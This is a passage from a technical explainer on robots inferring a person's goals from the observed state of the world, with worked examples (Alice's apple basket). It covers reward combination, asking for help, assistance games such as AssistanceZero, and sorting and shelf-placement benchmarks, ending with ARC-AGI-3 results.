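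In the gridworld tests, Shah and colleagues simply added the two rewards, $\theta_{\text{Alice}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$. They call this the *additive method* and also describe a *Bayesian method*, which uses the instruction earlier. The Gaussian prior in RLSP is normally centred on zero. The Bayesian method centres it on $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ instead and uses the weights that RLSP then finds as the final reward:

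$$\theta_{\text{final}}=\arg\max_\theta\Big[\ln p(s_0\mid\theta)-\frac{\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{spec}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big]$$

When $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ is zero, as in the apple world, the two methods are identical, because the $\lambda$ term disappears from the additive method and the Bayesian prior is centred on zero as usual.

The additive and Bayesian methods differ when there is a real instruction. Suppose a designer specifies a reward of 1 per apple in the basket, and the prior has a variance of 1. In the three-step example, RLSP infers a weight of 0.27 from two apples, so the additive method with $\lambda=1$ gives 1.27. The Bayesian method gives about 0.61, because someone who valued apples at 1 would probably have added three. The robot harvests under either weight, but under the Bayesian one it would give up harvesting sooner if harvesting conflicted with something else.

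Now suppose Alice wants the basket emptied and specifies a reward of −0.2 per apple. Unlike Alice in the example, the robot can take apples out. The additive method with $\lambda=1$ gives a weight of 0.27 − 0.2 = 0.07, and the Bayesian method gives about 0.21. Both weights are positive, so the robot adds apples instead of removing them. It empties the basket only if the designer raises $\lambda$ above about 1.35 or lowers the prior's variance below 0.2.

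There is no obvious right value for $\lambda$. The size of the inferred weight depends on RLSP's assumptions about how reliable Alice is and how long she worked, while the designer chooses the scale of the specified reward. Shah and colleagues could tune $\lambda$ because they knew the true reward, but a designer who needs RLSP does not know it.

Shah and colleagues point out a flaw in the Bayesian method's prior, though the method looks more principled. Centring the prior on $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ assumes that Alice's own reward was probably close to her instruction. But she probably gives the instruction because she wants to change a state she has already arranged to her liking, so her reward and the instruction should differ in a predictable way. If the prior gave little probability to weights near $\theta_{\text{spec}}$, though, the robot would ignore the instruction.

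To compare the methods, Shah and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 1 and varied the standard deviation of each method's prior. A wider prior allows larger inferred weights, which in the additive method has the same effect as lowering $\lambda$. They measured the share of the best possible true reward that the robot earned in the vase, train and battery worlds. They left out the apple world, where the methods coincide.

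With ordinary planning, the robot often behaved identically under both methods, so the researchers repeated the comparison with planners that choose somewhat at random, which makes small differences in the weights visible. The methods still performed very similarly, though there was some evidence that the additive one was slightly more robust. The additive method also has the advantage of working when the two rewards use different features. These results can't show that either method resolves conflicts well, because in all three worlds the instruction was incomplete but never contrary to what Alice wanted.

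### When the two rewards disagree

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, consider the harder case in which one of the rewards is wrong despite high confidence in it. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast, but her past choices suggest that she prefers cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may be trying to eat better and giving in to temptation. Adding the rewards produces a single compromise that includes no uncertainty about what she wants. They argue that the robot should instead keep a range of possible rewards and, while it learns more, avoid actions that would prevent it from pursuing any one of them later.

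They measure what an action $a$ would close off by comparing it with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{Impact}(s,a)=\mathbb E_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing)-Q_r(s,a),\,0\big)\big]$$

Here $Q_r$ is the value of an action if $r$ is the true reward, and the average runs over the rewards the robot considers possible. The robot subtracts a multiple of this impact from an action's value when it chooses what to do next, but it doesn't count the impact of later actions when it plans. It can therefore start a plan with irreversible steps and pause just before the step that would rule something out.

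The researchers tested this in a small kitchen where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. In one test, the kitchen already contained a cake. RLSP inferred a reward of about 0.1 per cake, while the instruction specified a reward of 1. With six of the seven methods for combining these rewards, the robot baked another cake, as the researchers intended. The seventh method treated both rewards as noisy readings of the true reward, which gave an average of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71. That left about a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake, so the robot didn't bake another.

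Without the instruction, this case would be like the apple basket. One cake on the counter is weak evidence that anyone wants a second, and RLSP gives cakes a positive weight because its features count them. The instruction makes another cake a reasonable choice.

In another test, the researchers wrote both rewards by hand. One gave 1 for toast and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake. The sensible course is to make dough, which both need, and then stop. With the additive method, the robot always made toast. *Multitask Inverse Reward Design* (MIRD) simulates agents that follow each reward, mixes their behaviour in random proportions and infers a reward from each mixture. The larger reward overrode the smaller one least often with MIRD and a variant of it, although both methods sometimes led the robot to do nothing.

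In the orchard, the equivalent of making dough would be to pick an apple, which the tree will replace, and carry it to the basket. If apples can't be taken back out of the basket, dropping the apple in rules out "exactly two", so the robot should check with Alice before dropping it.

### Doing the wrong job

Shah and colleagues count it as a success that RLSP can learn a task from the apples and batteries worlds, but they say this isn't clearly desirable, because the robot may perform the inferred task instead of the one Alice assigns. The basket that Alice wanted emptied is an example of this problem.

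They suggest separating the task that Alice was doing, $\theta_{\text{task}}$, from the background conditions that she respected while doing it, $\theta_{\text{frame}}$. If she walked to the black door without breaking a vase, reaching that door was her task, and keeping vases intact was a background condition. A robot that she sends to the purple door should adopt only the condition:

$$\theta_{\text{final}}=\theta_{\text{frame}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

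This would remove much of the conflict, but it would also undo the result in the apple world. The robot would discard harvesting because it was Alice's task, and since $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ is zero, only the background conditions would remain. The robot could satisfy those by standing still. A designer would need another rule, for example that the robot may take up Alice's task only when it has none of its own. Even then, a zero reward given by mistake would look the same as one given because the designer wanted the robot to wait.

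It is also hard to separate tasks from conditions using only one state. RLSP returns a weight for apples and a weight for broken vases, but doesn't mark which is a task and which is a condition. Shah and colleagues suggest comparing several people, which would again require more than one basket.

### When to ask

They also suggest that combining the rewards may be the wrong approach. The robot could instead use the inferred reward to tell Alice about a conflict and ask her what she wants. If she has asked it to empty the basket, the robot could point out that somebody seems to have been filling the basket.

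Whether the robot should ask a question depends on how unsure it is and how much a mistake would matter. Suppose the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. A robot that is 60% sure Alice had finished can expect 0.2 from acting on its best guess, while a truthful answer would guarantee 1. It should ask unless the harm from interrupting exceeds that 0.8 gain. Once it has watched her leave the basket alone and is 98% sure, its best guess is worth about 0.96, so asking would gain only about 0.04, too little to justify even a small interruption.

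Jeon and colleagues extend this to choosing which kind of feedback to request. The robot estimates how much each kind would reduce its uncertainty about the reward and requests the most informative one, taking the person's time into account if necessary. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were best at first, when the robot had little information, and comparisons between two behaviours were best later. A robot at the basket may already have a rough estimate of Alice's goal, so a comparison such as "two apples or three?" may be enough.

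An agent also needs to ask its questions at the right time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that people would be unhappy with a household robot that had to learn how they want their walls painted before it would bake a cake.

One objection to asking is that a cautious robot will get little done. In reply, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) prove in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* that, in the setting they study, any algorithm that avoids irreparable errors by asking for help also earns a high reward, even in worlds where some damage is irreversible. Its total shortfall in reward grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. This guarantee is about the long run, so we can't use it to work out how many questions Alice would have to answer in a single morning.

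### The observed state in an assistance game

Asking, watching and working can all be parts of one decision problem, called an *assistance game*. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, who used one to train an assistant for building houses in Minecraft, define it as a game between a person and an assistant with the same reward function. The reward depends on parameters $\theta$ that only the person knows at the start. At each step both of them act, and they succeed or fail together:

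$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the person and the robot, and $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are their actions. Laidlaw and colleagues trace the idea to Fern and others (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and others (2016), who called it *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*.

The robot's objective in an assistance game is what Alice wants, not the specified reward of zero. It has to act on its beliefs about what she wants, so policies that tie under the specified reward can have different expected returns under those beliefs.

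Shah's dissertation uses this kind of model to deal with the status quo bias. Learning from the state of the world then needs no separate justification, because a robot that has to maximise a reward it doesn't know gains from using any evidence about it. The observed state provides a starting belief, which the robot updates as it interacts with the person:

$$b_0(\theta)\propto p(s_0\mid\theta)\,p(\theta),\qquad b_{t+1}(\theta)\propto b_t(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H_t\mid s_t,\theta)$$

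In the three-step example with weights of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the robot starts with beliefs of about 0.17, 0.38 and 0.45, based on the basket. It then watches Alice make one more choice, where only the next state counts. If she adds an apple, the beliefs become about 0.12, 0.36 and 0.53. If she rests, they become 0.22, 0.41 and 0.37, and indifference (a weight of 0) becomes the most likely explanation. A single action can change the robot's conclusion because the evidence from the basket was weak.

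The standard definition can already represent this evidence. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), as in Laidlaw and colleagues' version, the starting state and the goal come from a joint distribution that both players know. If the two are independent, the starting state carries no information about the goal. RLSP links them by modeling Alice's past.

The robot may need a different model for what Alice does after it arrives. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* stresses that the meaning of an action depends on the person's whole policy. When Alice filled the basket, she had no robot to inform. Once she knows a robot is watching, she may drop in an apple to show it what to do, which makes the same action stronger evidence of her goal.

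Alice's wishes may also have changed since the morning. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the person's preference to differ from round to round, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins. A robot that expects such changes should rely less on the basket than on what Alice is doing now.

Further interaction can correct a poor starting belief, but only among the goals that the robot considers possible. Under Bayes' rule, a goal with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever Alice does. If the robot's only feature is the apple count and Alice wants exactly two apples, she can remove the third apple each time the robot adds it, and the robot will conclude that she dislikes apples. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition lets $\theta$ stand for any information that describes the goal, so a designer can include a target number, but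 only before the game starts.

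## Newer tests in which the goal is not stated

The apple robot chooses among a few weights on a few features. Laidlaw and colleagues built the *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* to test assistance games on a larger scale. In it, an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

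### Building a house without the plan

The building site is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, and each cell holds one of ten kinds of block, including air. At every step, the person and the assistant can each move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The assistant sees the site and the person's actions, but only the person sees the plan, which specifies the right block for every cell. The plans come from houses that people had built in Minecraft, some of which the researchers held back for testing. Real houses have floors, walls and roofs in fairly predictable places, so the problem is easier than the number $10^{400}$ makes it sound.

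A change that brings the site one step closer to the plan earns 1 point, and a change in the wrong direction loses 1. (The printed formula subtracts in the wrong order and would reward mistakes, but the explanation beside it is clear.) The person and the assistant share this reward. The assistant learns from it during training, on houses whose plans the program knows. When it helps with a new house, it can use only the site and the person's actions.

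If the assistant believes with probability $p$ that a certain block belongs in an empty cell, the expected reward for placing it there is

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1$$

Placing the block therefore gains points on average only if the assistant gives it more than a 50% chance of being right. At the start of training the assistant has learned little about houses, so most of its changes are wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues think this is why PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed in this game. It learned that building tends to lose points and ended up building almost nothing.

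Their algorithm, *AssistanceZero*, separates working out the plan from deciding what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can look ahead because it is given the rules of the game. In the building game, the reward and the person's next action depend on the hidden plan, so the assistant has to predict them. Its network uses the history of the site and both players' actions to estimate which block belongs in each cell, what the person will do next, which of the assistant's actions look promising and how much reward is still to come.

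Before acting, the assistant runs many short simulations:

1. It picks a promising action for itself and draws an action for the person from its predictions.
2. It works out what the site would look like and estimates the reward by averaging over the plans it considers possible.
3. It continues in this way until it reaches a situation it has not yet considered, where the network's estimate of future reward stands in for the rest.
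4. After the last simulation, it favours the actions that the search chose most often.

After each batch of practice, the researchers train the network to match the real plan, the person's real actions, the search's choices and the rewards that followed.

RLSP calculates how probable the observed state would be under each possible reward. AssistanceZero instead learns to infer goals directly from evidence by practising on many houses whose plans are known. The designer doesn't have to write down a formula for how people build, but does need many example goals. Someone training a robot for Alice's orchard would have to collect examples of what people want from orchards.

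The assistant can also learn from being corrected. In one example from Laidlaw and colleagues, it built the walls too high, the person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then broke the rest. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that the wall has a fourth row. By the formula above, each block in that row has an expected reward of 0.4, so the assistant builds the row. If the person's correction lowers the probability to 5%, breaking each remaining block has an expected reward of 0.9.

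### Results with simulated and real builders

Laidlaw and colleagues first tested the assistants with simulated people on houses that the assistants had not seen in training. In the table, the simple simulated person imitates recordings of real builders, while the stronger one also plans ahead. The last column gives the share of the whole house that the assistant built. Wrong changes lower this score, so an assistant whose wrong changes outweighed its correct ones would score below zero.

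| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Simple | PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Simple | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Simple | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Stronger | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Stronger | Imitates builders | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
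| Stronger | Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Stronger | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

With the simple person, AssistanceZero built 27.0% of the house. The person built about 53% and made 42 fewer changes than when working alone. Switching off the search during the test made no difference, so the search is useful mainly for training the network.

The two imitating assistants resemble common ways of training language models. The first learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated episodes with the plan removed, much as a code-completion program learns from existing code. The researchers made the second by training the first further on recordings of an expert human helper. Both acted too rarely to help much. AssistanceZero saved the stronger person 66 changes, although the small rise in the share of the house completed is within the margin of error.

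These experiments also tested RLSP's assumption that people are Boltzmann-rational. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people with recordings of real ones. One, trained by reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness, approximates a Boltzmann-rational builder. After three minutes it had finished 79% of a house, while real people had finished 25%. Its prediction error on real people's actions was 12.23, compared with 1.89 for the best imitation model. If the error uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model did worse than assigning equal probability to each of the game's 20,000 or so possible actions, which would give an error of about 9.9. A less reliable Boltzmann builder might have matched real people more closely, but assistants trained with the reward-maximising builders were also the worst at helping the other simulated people.

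Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the assistant that imitates a human helper, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper who couldn't see the plan. The order of these four conditions was balanced because people get faster at building the same house. Participants didn't know which helper they had. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. With 16 participants, the size of the benefit is still uncertain.

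In this game, the assistant gets little of its evidence from work done before it arrived. It is present from the first step and sees the person outline a foundation or start a roof. Even the network's input for the current site includes part of this history, because it marks who last changed each cell.

When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the network's memory, the assistant still received the current site with those marks, but its share of the house fell from about 25% to roughly zero. This suggests that the assistant relies on remembering what happened. A half-built house may still contain enough information to infer the goal, though, because removing the memory may have just made the network harder to train. A direct test would give the assistant a house that somebody had half built, remove the marks, and score its predictions for the remaining cells before the person did anything else.

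### Completing an arrangement

Household sorting tests come closer to that situation. ConSOR, the tidying program from Ramachandruni and colleagues, has to infer from the objects already in containers how to sort the ones still on a table. The score is the number of objects somebody would have to move to correct the arrangement, and only a score of zero counts as a success. ConSOR rarely failed on familiar kinds of object, and when it did, it misplaced between 1.0 and 1.4 objects on average. An older method did worse, even though it was told which type of scheme to use. It succeeded 89% to 93% of the time on three schemes, but it always failed on the scheme that puts one of everything in each container, because it works by grouping similar objects.

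All of ConSOR's evidence about the scheme in a test scene comes from the scene itself. A program made each scene by generating a complete arrangement by rule and then moving randomly chosen objects back to the table. Random removal eliminates information that a person's half-finished work could contain. Somebody unpacking shopping, for example, might put the frozen food away first, so the items still on the counter would indicate her priorities and how far she had got.

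It also makes the inference simpler than the one from Alice's basket. If every object is equally likely to be moved back to the table, whatever the scheme, then two schemes that agree about all the objects still in containers explain the scene equally well. Ramachandruni and colleagues show a pair of scenes that differ only in whether a pen or a cloth belongs with a pot. One scene follows a scheme based on how people handle objects, and the other follows one based on shop categories. If the pen and the cloth are both still on the table, the objects in the containers favour neither scheme, and a model of effort would not help because the scene does not result from anyone's effort.

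Ramachandruni and Chernova built a harder test from real people's arrangements. Each of their 72 participants arranged six sets of objects in one setting, such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. The researchers then removed objects at random, as in the earlier work, leaving between zero and twelve in place.

With eight or twelve objects in place, ConSOR made about as many errors from the scene alone as a language-model method that had seen one of the person's earlier arrangements. A well-filled shelf can therefore be about as informative as an earlier arrangement. When few objects were in place, programs were better at working out which objects belonged together than at choosing a shelf for them. Someone who wants all the mugs together may not care whether they go on the left or the right, and an almost empty cabinet gives little evidence of a preference.

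The researchers also showed the results to 108 online raters, who first studied the person's other arrangements. Depending on the type of furniture, 24% to 29% of them judged ConSOR's result a perfect match. Between 38% and 61% said the same of the best-scoring program, which used both the scene and the earlier arrangements. For one type of furniture, 27% of raters thought none of the programs had matched the person's preferences, and some explained that they couldn't tell what those preferences were. A low score in this test can therefore reflect an unclear goal as well as a weak program.

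### A current language model at the shelf

*OMAR* (Kreis, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) uses a much newer language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to help a robot arm place an object it has never seen on a shelf that already holds groceries and household goods. Nobody tells the robot how the shelf is organised. It photographs the shelf from several angles and lists each object's contents, packaging, position and orientation, and whether it is edible. GPT-5.6 Sol uses the list to infer how the shelf is organised and to rank places for the new object, and other software checks which of those places the arm can reach.

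The main score, *semantic fit*, measures how well the new object matches its nearest neighbours, using at most three of them. It averages comparisons of contents, packaging, edibility and whether the objects are upright or lying down. Over three sets of 100 simulated shelves, the robot scored between 60% and 63%. A robot that looked only for a place where the object would fit scored between 50% and 53%.

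The second robot ignores what the objects are, but it still scores high because partial matches earn credit. Consider an upright bottle of detergent beside an upright bottle of ketchup. The packaging and orientation match, the edibility doesn't, and the contents might have a similarity of 0.2, so the semantic fit is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0.2)/4 = 55%, although few people would keep detergent there. The gain of roughly 8 to 11 points over the second robot is therefore more useful than a raw score such as 60%, which doesn't mean that the robot found the right place six times in ten.

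In a smaller, more direct test of the inference, Kreis and colleagues generated shelves on which one property followed a pattern and the others were random. On a shelf sorted by packaging, for example, the robot should put a can with other cans, whatever they contain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on these shelves, and a formula that gave every property equal weight scored 78%. The gap was 4 points when the pattern was in contents or edibility and 10 points when it was in orientation. The language model seems to notice which property matters on each shelf, but its advantage over the formula is modest. Other language models chose the weights for this score, so it partly measures whether language models agree with one another.

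All the evidence about the scheme comes from the shelf. However, a program arranged the shelves, and it tended to put objects of the same category near one another, so they contain no trace of a person's effort or of an interruption. The robot also knows that it has to put the object somewhere on the shelf, so it never has to consider whether the owner had finished, which is the hardest part of the apple case.

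### Games with no instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) consists of small visual games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player is not told what these actions do, what counts as winning, or even what kind of task it is.

Players can learn the goals of these games in other ways. Each game has at least six levels, and its designers made the first one easy so that players could learn how the game works. A player who does the right thing there, even by luck, sees the level end and can apply the lesson to the next. Finishing a level therefore acts as a reward, so reward is rare but not absent. The designers checked that a million random moves would not complete any of the later levels.

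According to *VISTA* (2026), which evaluates an agent on the public games, the score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number that first-time human players need. An agent gets full credit for a level if it matches the human number, partial credit if it needs more actions, and none if it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more. An agent can therefore lose points by using actions to find out what the goal is.

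When the foundation published its paper in spring 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own methods for preserving its model's earlier reasoning, so 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models from different companies.

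The 37-point difference for the same model suggests that these games depend heavily on keeping track of a long series of experiments. With Alice's basket, by contrast, the robot has to infer the goal before it has tried anything. If it adds a third apple, it gets no confirmation, such as the end of a level, that it was right.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), for which people thought aloud while playing, found that both people and language models infer some of the rules from the picture alone, before triggering them, by analogy with familiar things. But a designer arranged the opening picture so that a newcomer could learn from it, whereas Alice arranged her apples for her own purposes. A player can ask why the designer put an object in a particular place, but there is no interrupted task to infer.

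### Tests that isolate the observed state

The assistant in the Minecraft game can watch the person, and the player in ARC-AGI-3 can experiment, so neither test isolates inference from a state. ConSOR and the shelf-stacking robot have to infer the scheme from one scene. The program in the larger sorting study has to do the same when it sees only the current scene of a participant's arrangement, but not when it sees what the person did before.

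These sorting tests isolate the state, but they don't require reasoning about the past, because a program can learn what finished shelves look like. The cookie-crumb experiment by Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger requires such reasoning, and its participants saw no movement and received no feedback. Chandra and colleagues' letter-block task is even closer to the apple basket, because the observer sees an interrupted piece of work. However, the scores in these two tests don't measure how often an observer identifies a real person's goal.

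The sorting study could supply that measure with one change to how the researchers collect the data. They would record each person filling a pantry and show the program only the shelves as they stood at a random moment, with no sign of which objects still had to be put away. The person's next moves would be the correct answer. Some of the moments should come after the person had finished, so that a program that always added one more object would lose points.
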